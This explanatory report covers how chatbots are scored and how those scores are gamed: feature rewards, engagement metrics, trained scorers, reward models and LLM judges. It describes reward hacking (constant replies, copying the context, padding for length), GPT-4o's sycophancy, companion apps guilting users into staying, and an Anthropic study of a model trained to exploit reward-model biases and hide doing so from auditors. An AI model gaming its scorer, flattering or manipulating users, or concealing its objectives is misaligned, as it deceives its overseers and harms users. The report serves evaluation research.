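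For questions the curve is much flatter, and the fall from 3.07 to 2.84 is about the smallest that 100 raters per version can distinguish from chance. Workers enjoyed the chatbot most when two-thirds of its replies contained a question, although people ask one in only 29% of theirs. Even when nearly every reply contained a question, just 11.9% of workers complained that it asked too many. By contrast, too many questions was a common complaint about Hugging Face's chatbot in ConvAI2. See and colleagues suspect that workers tolerated the questions because their task was to get to know each other.

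Reducing repetition helped most. The basic version constantly reused its own phrases and scored 2.35 for enjoyment, while a version that avoided this scored 2.89. Adding control over questions brought the chatbot level with the ConvAI2 winner, which was trained on about 12 times as much text. Adjusting countable features can therefore bring real improvement, at least when the developer tests each setting with people.

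An organiser could reward closeness to the best level instead of the highest level, for example with the term −|x − 0.21| for word rarity. But individual replies can differ widely from the average, so a chatbot could also reach 0.21 by mixing dull replies with gibberish.

The quality of replies also depends on how the developer produces a feature. See and colleagues tried two methods for getting a chatbot to ask questions. One trained the chatbot on examples with different shares of questions, and it learned to ask them where they fitted. The other directly raised the probability of question words while the chatbot was writing. Raising it too far produced replies like "What???????" and "Who? When? How?", which a program that counts question marks can't distinguish from genuine questions.

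### Training chatbots on the features

Saleh and colleagues went further and trained chatbots on the features by reinforcement learning, which scores a chatbot's replies and makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score well. Each chatbot trained by talking with a frozen copy of itself. The researchers used five features as rewards and two training methods, one that adjusted the chatbot's choices word by word and another that also adjusted a plan for the whole reply. Pairing each reward with each method produced ten single-reward chatbots. Paid workers then talked to the chatbots for as long as they liked and rated them on four scales from 1 to 7.

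The most instructive pair are the two chatbots that earned their reward by asking questions.

| Training method | Quality (1–7) | Sum of the four ratings | Average chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 2.39 | 9.80 | 12.98 |
| Word by word and whole reply | 3.27 | 14.14 | 11.68 |

Both chatbots were trained on the same reward function, which scored the questions they asked. The word-by-word method collected more reward during training because its chatbot soon learned to repeat one question, but people gave that chatbot the lowest ratings of all ten. The other chatbot asked more varied questions and got the highest ratings. In a contest scored by questions, the lowest-rated chatbot would have beaten the highest-rated one.

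Next, the researchers combined all five features in a weighted sum, hoping that nothing could exploit all five at once. The weights were 0.5 for avoiding repetition, 0.25 for questions, 0.15 for sentiment, and 0.05 each for similarity and avoiding abusive language. This time neither method produced an obvious trick, but the better one raised the chatbot's total score only slightly, from 14.27 before reinforcement learning to 14.49. The word-by-word method lowered it to 13.84.

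Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used more than 14,000 recorded exchanges to train chatbots on a score that combined the chatbots' questions with users' reactions. One chatbot trained without constraints asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum length of 30 tokens (words or parts of words). It typically produced questions such as "where did you say to me?"

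Their remedy was to charge the chatbot for drifting away from ordinary language. If p is the probability that the original chatbot gives to an output and q is the probability that the trained one gives to it, training maximises

average reward / c − average of log(q / p)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained chatbot has moved from the original, and c sets the weight of the reward relative to it. A chatbot that writes things the original would almost never write receives a large penalty. Under this rule, the chatbots became polite and cheerful instead of incoherent, and their total score across five ratings rose from 11.91 to between 13.98 and 14.67, depending on the version.

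However, when Jaques and colleagues compared these chatbots with the original, they found that training had improved users' measured reactions but not the quality ratings. This is gaming, even though the chatbots spoke normal English and nobody intended it. The penalty prevents absurd replies but doesn't correct for what the features fail to measure. It is also up to developers to apply it, since an organiser can't make outside entrants use it and can see only whether their chatbots' replies make sense.

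### The Dippy Roleplay subnet

Bittensor is a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency according to how well their work scores. Each of its subnets is in effect a separate contest with its own rules. Impel Intelligence, the company behind the companion app Dippy, set up a subnet to find the best openly available model for role-play, in which the chatbot plays a character. Developers uploaded whole models to Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, so the organiser could run and measure them directly.

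In mid-2024, Impel Intelligence's *Dippy SN11*, the subnet's public documentation, listed four criteria.

| Criterion | What scores higher | How to raise it without better role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | A model that takes up less disk space | Start from a smaller model |
| Speed | A faster model | Start from a smaller or simpler model |
| Output similarity | Replies closer to those in a dataset | Train on the dataset's replies |
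| "Vibe matching" | Replies close to the input in length | Count the words in the input |

Scoring size and speed makes sense because companies pay for every second of computing and users dislike waiting. But neither measures what the chatbot says, and when they are added to the other scores, a developer can make up for worse conversation with a smaller or faster model. An organiser who needs models that are cheap to run can set a limit and give no credit for going below it. The subnet set a maximum size but still rewarded models for being smaller.

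Output similarity comes closest to measuring role-play, but it has the main problem of reference replies, which is that many other replies would be just as good. The subnet also planned to evaluate models on public datasets, so a developer who knows which datasets it uses can train a model to reproduce their replies.

Vibe matching probably started from the reasonable observation that a long speech is an odd answer to "hi", but a user who types "I open the door" may well want a paragraph about the room behind it rather than a four-word reply. A chatbot could get a perfect vibe matching score by repeating every message back to the user. None of the four criteria directly checks whether the chatbot stays in character or remembers the plot. Impel Intelligence evidently noticed this omission, because it planned to add scores for coherence and creativity in the same phase of the project.

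In later documentation, Dippy described the scoring as constantly evolving and ranked models by win rate, the share of rival models that each one outscored. It also reported "blatant model copying", a problem unrelated to the scored features. All entries were public, so anyone could download the leading model and resubmit it under another name. A copy gives the organiser nothing new, but it can take prize money from the original model's developer.

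The remedy was a time penalty. In leaderboard code published by Dippy, the program reduces the score of the later of two submissions before comparing them:

adjusted score = (1 − penalty) × score

If the penalty is 3% and the leader scores 0.80, an exact copy drops to 0.776 and loses, but a copy that a developer has tuned to score 0.83 drops to 0.805 and wins. That developer deserves to win only if the extra 0.03 reflects better role-play, which depends on how well the scoring function measures role-play. The penalty also applies to latecomers who built their models from scratch, so they need to beat the leader by about 3%.

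The subnet no longer works on role-play. Learn Bittensor's *Dippy Studio* lists it as a platform for generating media.

### Chai's scores from user behaviour

Instead of counting features of a reply, an organiser with a popular app can count what users do after reading it. Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the company argues that ratings by hired judges are slow, expensive and subjective, while users show what they like by continuing to chat and by coming back. Its main score is mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session:

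MCL = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_S) / S

where S is the number of sessions and n is the number of user messages in each. Its other important score, retention, is the share of new users who still use the app after a given number of days, usually 30. Retention is closer to what the company wants but takes a month to measure.

Chai also used behaviour to label individual replies as good (1) or bad (0) without asking anybody to read them. It tried three kinds of label:

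- A reply is good if the user goes on to send at least a certain number of further messages, such as one or two.
- A reply is good if the user doesn't press the button that asks for a different one.
- A reply is good if the user gives it enough stars. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies.

Chai trained a reward model on millions of labelled replies. This small language model estimates the probability that a reply is good in its context. The chatbot itself, which was unchanged, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.62%, but writing them takes four times as much computation. Making users wait shortened conversations, by 3.01% for an artificial delay of one second and by 6.10% for two seconds.

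Chai ran A/B tests of the system, randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without the reward model. Random assignment matters because the app's users and interface kept changing, and a chatbot tested on a busy weekend could otherwise look better than one tested on a Monday. According to the paper's summary, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

These two figures don't belong to the same result, as a 30-day test of three reward models shows.

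| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, so Chai would have picked the worst one for keeping users if it had chosen by conversation length alone. The model that hardly lengthened conversations raised retention about twice as much, a difference that is unlikely to be chance given margins of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points. The paper has flaws, including placeholders where some results should be, but this comparison used randomly assigned groups, which makes it stronger evidence than most in the field.

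Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, so the ratings gave a model little to learn from. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.24%, well within the margin of error, while one trained to predict ratings of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.81%.

Chai later invited outside developers to compete on its app through the Chai Prize, which it launched in 2023 with $1 million in prize money. Developers submitted language models, Chai served them to its users, and the users' live feedback determined the leaderboard. This kind of contest has no hidden test set to leak, because the contexts are whatever users type. But it needs a lot of traffic. Irvine and colleagues kept their tests of conversation length running until each group had at least 20,000 sessions, and a contest needs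 that many for every entry. It also has to run all the models on equally fast hardware or make allowance for speed, since a two-second delay roughly cancels out a modest improvement in a chatbot's replies.

### Whether longer conversations are better ones

The company argues that people who enjoy a conversation tend to continue it, that nobody pays them to, and that a chatbot meant for entertainment has succeeded if they are entertained. Some independent evidence supports this. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the 100 highest-rated conversations in their data with the 100 lowest-rated and found that people talked longer and wrote more in the highest-rated ones.

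That comparison shows that good conversations tend to be long, but not that prolonging a conversation makes it good. Of the ten chatbots in the experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the one that repeated one question had the worst ratings and the longest chats. Jaques and colleagues trained one chatbot to prolong conversations and another to make users express positive feelings. The first got a total rating of 13.57 and the second 15.40, but the margins of error were about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the difference is only suggestive.

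Conversations can also grow longer for bad reasons. A user who has to explain the same thing three times sends more messages than one whom the chatbot understands at once. For a chatbot that books restaurants, short conversations are usually the successful ones.

Chai's continuation label also penalizes goodbyes. It counts the last reply in every conversation as bad, even if the user enjoyed the conversation and left to go to bed. A friendly "Sleep well!" is nearly always the last reply, so a reward model trained on this label learns to score it low and to favor replies to "goodnight" that keep the user from leaving.

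*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the reply pressured the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by a factor of up to 14. The effect was explained by curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Participants also reported feeling manipulated and being more inclined to leave the app for good. The study doesn't show that the apps were trained on conversation length, but it does show that scoring chatbots by message count would favour those that reply this way.

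Explicit approval from users is a safer signal than time spent, but it has its own bias, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

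An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply's total score is a weighted sum of the main signal and users' thumbs ratings, and flattery lowers the first by 0.3 points and raises the second by 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.24 + 0.10 = −0.14, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, so training encourages it, even though the main signal still has the larger weight.

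OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the new version from going out. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it relied on the favourable results and released the new version. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

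## Scoring by models trained to predict human ratings

A trained scorer learns from examples which features of a reply matter, whereas a weighted sum relies on a person to think of them all. Its developer collects pairs of a context and a reply, labels each pair, and trains a neural network to predict the label. The label can be a human rating or a record of whether the reply actually came after the context. The developer then tests the scorer on new pairs, usually by calculating how closely its scores correlate with human ratings.

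### ADEM

Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues introduced ADEM, an early trained scorer, in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017). They collected four replies to each of 1,026 Twitter contexts, one newly written by a person and three from different chatbots. Paid workers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5.

ADEM still needs a reference reply. An encoder, which the researchers had first trained as part of a chatbot, turns the context, the reply and the reference reply into lists of 50 numbers, the vectors c, r and g. The score is

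s = (cᵀMr + gᵀNr − α) / β

The first term measures how well the reply matches the context, and the second how well it matches the reference. The constants α and β put the result on the 1-to-5 scale. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to reduce the squared difference between the score and the human rating.

On 616 replies kept out of training, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. ADEM's average scores also ranked the three chatbots and the human writers in almost the same order as people did, but ranking only four sources is an easy test.

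An organiser needs to score chatbots whose replies were not in the scorer's training data. Lowe and colleagues therefore left each source out of training in turn and tested ADEM on that source's replies. The correlation fell to between 0.03 and 0.22. Some of this fall is expected, because replies from one source differ less in quality than replies from four. But for a chatbot that selected ready-made replies, the correlation was only 0.03, so ADEM's scores were practically useless for identifying its good replies.

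### Learning from true and random replies

Human ratings are expensive, and a new kind of conversation may need new ones. Recorded conversations provide free labels instead. The message that actually came next gets a 1, and a message from some other conversation gets a 0. If r is the true reply and r′ the random one, training minimises

loss = −log s(c, r) − log(1 − s(c, r′))

With unlimited data, the best possible scorer would output

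s(c, r) = p(r | c) / (p(r | c) + p(r))

where p(r | c) is how often the reply follows this context and p(r) is how often it occurs overall. A reply that follows the context one time in 1,000 but makes up only one in 100,000 messages overall scores 0.99. "I don't know" is about equally common everywhere, so it scores around 0.5. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, count this as an advantage, because it marks down dull replies that suit any context.

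USR combines several scores into one, using a regression fitted to human ratings. Two of the scores come from networks trained on true and random replies. One network compares the reply with the context and a fact the speaker was supposed to use, and the other compares it with the fact alone. Another score comes from hiding the words of the reply one at a time and measuring how much probability a language model gives to each hidden word, which helps detect unnatural sentences.

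USR's correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.42 on one set of conversations and 0.47 on PersonaChat, a collection of persona conversations like those in ConvAI2. METEOR, the best of the word-overlap scores, reached 0.34 and 0.25, while two human raters' scores correlated at 0.72 and 0.66. USR also ranked the handful of reply sources in the same order as people did. Even so, Mehri and Eskenazi advise developers to use it only for tuning their own chatbots, alongside human evaluation, and not to claim that one method is better than another, which is what a contest would use it for.

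*Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MAUDE, which adds damaged replies, with words shuffled, missing or repeated, to the random ones. The researchers tested MAUDE on conversations that See and colleagues had collected with 28 versions of one chatbot. Its correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.24 over eight qualities but varied widely. It was 0.73 for how inquisitive the chatbot seemed, 0.23 for how much people enjoyed the conversation, and −0.04 for avoiding repetition. Ranking chatbots by MAUDE would therefore mainly reward inquisitiveness, although See and colleagues had found that asking more questions made little difference to enjoyment.

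MAUDE also detected damaged sentences much better than irrelevant ones. Repeating words in the true reply lowered the score by an average of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, but replacing the reply with a random message lowered it by only 0.29.

### Replies that the test did not include

A scorer's correlation with human ratings describes only the replies tested, which normally come from chatbots not trained to score well. Suppose a scorer is right about 999 of 1,000 possible replies but gives a perfect score to the last, which is terrible. A test on 100 random replies has about a 90% chance of missing the terrible reply, so the scorer will probably look excellent, but an entrant who can try all 1,000 will find that reply.

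The formula for the ideal scorer doesn't help with strange replies either. If a string of words never occurs in any conversation, both probabilities are zero and the formula gives 0/0. The network still outputs a number, but nothing in the data determines what it should be. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that newer scorers trained on the same data can behave very differently on unusual inputs, so good results on ordinary data guarantee little.

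Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, looked for such failures by altering Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher.

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score (1–5) | Scored higher than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Only the nouns | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 87% |

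The missing punctuation hardly bothered people, who gave a sample of these replies 4.83 on average. But removing it doesn't make the replies better than the originals, and an entrant can do it with one line of code. The gain of 0.1 can change a ranking because ADEM's scores for the originals had a standard deviation of only 0.34. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM avoided extreme scores. They blamed the squared error, which penalizes a wrong extreme guess heavily and makes a guess near the average fairly safe.

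The constant reply is more damaging because an entrant whose chatbot always said "fantastic! how are you?" would have beaten one whose chatbot gave the well-rated human replies.

ADEM's formula suggests why one reply can do well almost everywhere. For a given context and reference, it reduces to

s = a · r − b

where a depends on the context and the reference, and b is a constant. The score rises steadily as r moves in the direction of a. If a points in roughly the same direction for most contexts, a reply whose vector lies far along that direction will score well in most of them. Sai and colleagues found that ADEM's vectors for 200,000 replies did bunch together. Their average cosine similarity to the mean vector was about 0.6, where 1 would mean that they all pointed the same way. Reference replies go through the same encoder, so their vectors probably bunch together too.

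The researchers also searched 470,000 tweets for the one that ADEM scored highest in each context. These tweets averaged 3.93, above the 2.75 for real replies, but people gave a sample of 250 top-scoring replies only 1.9. In one conversation, a user was getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply expressing hope that the cold would clear up soon and 3.9 to one advertising an autographed item for sale. People rated them 5 and 1, respectively.

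### Training a chatbot on the score

A search through existing tweets can only find sentences that somebody has written, whereas reinforcement learning can produce new ones. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) observed this difference in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement* with AutoJudge, a scorer that resembles ADEM but needs no reference reply. Its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, and still 0.53 for chatbots left out of its training.

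When AutoJudge selected the best of five chatbots' replies at each turn, people rated the resulting conversations 3.47, compared with 3.31 for the best single chatbot. But when the researchers used the same scores as a reward for reinforcement learning, the reward rose from 21.7 to 37.4 while the conversations became incoherent or useless. The five chatbots' replies were similar to those in AutoJudge's training data, but reinforcement learning produced empty and repetitive replies, which the data didn't contain. Adding artificial bad examples to the data lowered AutoJudge's correlation with human ratings to 0.50 and didn't improve the chatbot.

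In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested scorers for this failure. They used reinforcement learning to train Blenderbot, then one of the best open chatbots, to maximise a scorer's output, and examined its replies after 7,500 updates. They ran this ten times for each scorer on each of three collections of conversations (DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat) and kept the highest-scoring run.

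The scorers were MAUDE, the full USR, and two of USR's parts. The researchers added ATT, which estimates whether a person wrote the reply, and BlenderLM, which measures the probability Blenderbot's language model assigns to the reply.

The chatbots typically ended up doing one of three things:

- **Copying the context.** The chatbot repeated what its partner had said, sometimes with small changes such as "I" for "you".
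- **A constant reply.** On DailyDialog, the chatbot trained on MAUDE answered everything with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?"
- **A template.** The chatbot put words from the context into a fixed frame, for example to say that it wasn't sure whether it would like to do whatever its partner had mentioned.

The researchers then applied each strategy mechanically and compared its scores with those of human replies. They also tried plain copying on every scorer. The table shows the results for DailyDialog, with each scorer's correlation with human ratings in the second column.

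| Scorer | Correlation | Original Blenderbot | Human replies | Learned strategy | Plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, true/random part | 0.56 | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 (copying) | 0.998 |
| USR, hidden-word part | 0.14 | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.505 (constant) | 0.811 |
| USR, combined | 0.56 | 4.95 | 7.90 | 7.09 (template) | 9.43 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.435 (constant) | 0.0002 |
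| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.985 (constant) | 0.921 |
| BlenderLM | 0.20 | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.239 (constant) | 0.233 |

Across the three datasets, the learned strategy outscored the human replies in 15 of 18 cases, and plain copying did so in 12. One exception was MAUDE on PersonaChat, where the constant reply scored 0.933 and the human replies scored 0.951. The constant reply was two questions, about work and free time, which is consistent with the high correlation between MAUDE's scores and inquisitiveness.

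Some of these scorers were poor to begin with. ATT gave even human replies scores near zero on DailyDialog. On PersonaChat, its scores correlated slightly negatively with human ratings, and its highest-scoring reply was a string of swear words, numbers and asterisks, which got 0.813 while human replies got 0.0024. But the true/random part of USR correlated with human ratings about as well as any scorer in the study, and it still gave a nearly perfect score to replies that copied the context.

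Copying probably works because true replies tend to share words with the context and a copy shares all of its words, which is also why copying lowered the chatbots' hits@1 scores in ConvAI2. The hidden-word part of USR also rewards copying, since a word hidden in a copied reply is still visible in the context.

### Combining scorers

The learned strategies worked less well against the combined USR score than against its components. On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the template scored below human replies. On PersonaChat, where the chatbot learned to copy, its replies scored only slightly above human ones, 7.54 to 7.51. Deriu and colleagues took this as a sign that the combination is harder to exploit.

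Two other results in the same paper weaken that conclusion. On Empathetic Dialogues, the template the researchers reconstructed by hand scored 7.24, but the trained chatbot averaged 8.67, above the human replies' 7.61. Plain copying also beat human replies on all three collections, scoring 9.43 against 7.90, 9.62 against 7.61 and 8.93 against 7.51. Reinforcement learning had failed to find the best trick, so an organiser who runs this test and finds no exploit can't conclude that there isn't one.

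Combining scorers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of k scorers equals the target quality plus an error with standard deviation σ, and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If four scorers' errors each have standard deviation σ and are uncorrelated, the error of their average has standard deviation 0.5σ. If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ of 0.6, the figure is 0.84σ, and adding more scorers can't reduce it below 0.77σ. Both parts of USR reward copying, so averaging them can't remove that error. ATT gave copies very low scores, so adding it might have helped against copying, but it tended to score gibberish too highly.

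Even when scorers' errors are unrelated, combining the scorers cancels those errors only for replies that nobody has selected, and an entrant looks for the reply on which the combined error is largest. Mehri and colleagues report that a nine-team contest for scoring methods showed the advantage of combining several scorers, but the advantage was in agreement with people, not resistance to gaming. The scorers also did worse on the test data than on the development data.

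Simple checks can catch the crudest strategies. To sort their results, Deriu and colleagues measured how often a chatbot repeated the same reply, how varied its words were, and how much each reply overlapped with its context. Fixed thresholds identified the strategy in 72% of cases. An organiser could run the same checks on entries, but an entrant who knows the thresholds can stay below them. The swearing chatbot would have passed the check for constant replies without being designed to, because it rearranged the same few symbols and gave its most frequent reply only 14% of the time.

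### Reward models

The most important trained scorers today are reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare two replies to the same context, and the reward model R learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(c, B) − R(c, A)))

Developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to raise R, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it originally wrote. Deriu and colleagues used the same procedure to break their scorers, but here developers hope to improve the chatbot. An organiser can also use a published reward model to rank entrants, as Bittensor's text-prompting subnet did.

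Reward models are much larger than ADEM or MAUDE and learn from far more data, but they still make many errors in recent tests. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of a good reply and a "hacked" one, written to exploit a weakness in the scorer. The models gave the good reply the higher score in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, where guessing would get 50%. On some types of attack, they did worse than guessing. On "hedge stripping", which removes cautious wording, one model chose the good reply in only 21% of pairs. Size alone didn't help, since a model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most attacks than some much smaller ones. The test covered only public models, so the leading companies' own reward models may be more robust.

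One remedy is to collect the tricks that a chatbot finds and retrain the reward model to penalise them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this with a list of exploited behaviours and replies that showed them. The retrained model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test data. When the researchers used it to train a chatbot, the reward kept rising, but results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, which follows a fairly regular law. Most of the tricks this chatbot used were new, so retraining had dealt with the known tricks but had not made the reward model hard to exploit.

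The paper instead proposes looking for exploits throughout training and adding penalties as they appear. A developer can do this because the chatbot is still in training, but an organiser who promised entrants a fixed scoring function can't change it halfway through without changing the contest.

### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

In the experiments so far, chatbots found a scorer's errors by trial and error, but a modern language model can also learn about them from text. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested what a model does with such knowledge in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 biases of reward models, for instance that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and research summaries that presented these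 biases as real.

Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example replies and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47. They left out the other five and measured

exploitation rate = replies that apply the bias / replies where the bias could apply

The rate also rose for the five held-out biases, although training had never rewarded them. It was substantially lower in models that hadn't read the documents, so the documents made a difference. The trained model could also adopt new biases from text in its prompt. When the researchers gave it several news articles, one claiming that reward models favour code blocks, it sometimes put a pointless code block into its answer to a question about a different article.

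This shows that fixing the errors an entrant has trained on may not be enough, because the chatbot may also exploit others that were only described to it in text. It doesn't show that ordinary chatbots behave this way, since the biases were fictional and the researchers trained the model to exploit nearly all of them.

The researchers also trained the model to hide what it was doing and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three discovered that it was exploiting supposed biases in reward models. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an organiser testing a chatbot over a network would, and did not discover this.

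Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with the freely downloadable Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model with its training data. They replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies. Their model also exploited the five held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring replies generalised less well. After the main model was trained to conceal that it exploited the biases, it almost never admitted to doing so, even when the automated questioner already knew what they were.

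## Scoring by a language model with fixed instructions

An LLM judge needs only written instructions from the organiser, not training examples. It can follow an argument, detect when a reply ignores the question and give reasons for its choice, which is far more than BLEU or MAUDE can do.

It is still a fixed scoring function. Before any entries arrive, the organiser chooses the judge J, its instructions, the contexts and, if replies compete in pairs, the opponent's reply b to each context. The score is

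s = J(instructions, c, b, r)

and the entrant controls only r. An entrant can therefore search for replies that J overrates, just as Sai and colleagues searched for tweets that ADEM overrated. If the organiser replaces the judge, rewords the instructions or changes the opponent, the result is a different function.

### AlpacaEval 2.0 from prompt to win rate

AlpacaEval tests how well chatbots carry out single requests. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how version 2.0 works:

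1. The chatbot answers 805 fixed prompts, which the developers of the test chose to resemble what people had typed into an earlier public demo.
2. For each prompt, the program looks up the reply of a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.
3. It puts the prompt and both replies into a template, in random order and under neutral labels.
4. The judge, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, has to name the better reply. The program records the probability p that the judge gives to the tested chatbot's label.
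5. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage:

win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

If a chatbot's probabilities of winning on three prompts were 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, its win rate would be 60%, even though it is more likely to win than its opponent on only one of them. The opponent's win rate against itself is exactly 50%.

Testing 100 chatbots against the same opponent takes 100 pairings, whereas comparing them all with each other would take 4,950. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly, with 500 prompts and an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent.

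*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including mathematics, role-play and writing. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a new version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge reads one chatbot's answer at a time and grades it from 1 to 10. This is simple, but a judge that gives two answers a 9 might rate one higher if it saw them side by side. Grades also shift more than comparisons do when the judge changes, because one model may give a 7 to an answer that another would give an 8.

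Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Results like this made LLM judges popular. But they apply to ordinary replies, and an organiser also has to know which features of a reply, other than its quality, sway the judge.

### Biases towards position, length and the judge's own style

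Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges the two similar answers in both orders. They measured length bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and putting a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made each answer longer without adding information.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever answer came first | Preferred the padded answer |
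|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The position test was hard, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart. Position bias is also fairly easy to deal with. The organiser can randomise the order, as AlpacaEval does, or ask for a verdict in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. Both methods stop the judge from systematically favouring one entrant for its position, though they don't make it better at telling the answers apart.

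Length bias is a bigger problem in a contest because entrants choose how long their replies are. Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's instructions asking for as much detail as possible, and its AlpacaEval win rate against its own normal replies rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%. The request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

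People like longer replies too. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4 preferred the longer reply 68% of the time and people did so 64% of the time. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias. But the small gap was measured on replies from chatbots that nobody had tuned to AlpacaEval. Once chatbot developers competed on its leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

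Formatting is harder to separate from length. The padding in the test above was a numbered list, and Dubois and colleagues mention that LLM judges are also known to favour lists. *Justice or Prejudice?* describes several more biases, such as favouring replies that cite authorities or claim majority support.

The evidence that judges favour their own replies is mixed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They considered their data too limited to settle the question. In a later comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. Part of the gap was general leniency, since Mistral Large also gave GPT-3.5 a win rate of 28.9%, compared with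 19.3% from GPT-4 Turbo. All three judges ranked the five chatbots in the same order.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and still found all three of these biases, with length affecting the judges more than position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's.

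### Length control in AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot's win rate would be if its replies were as long as the opponent's. They couldn't simply cut the replies to size, so they estimated the answer with a regression on the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / σ) + ψγ)

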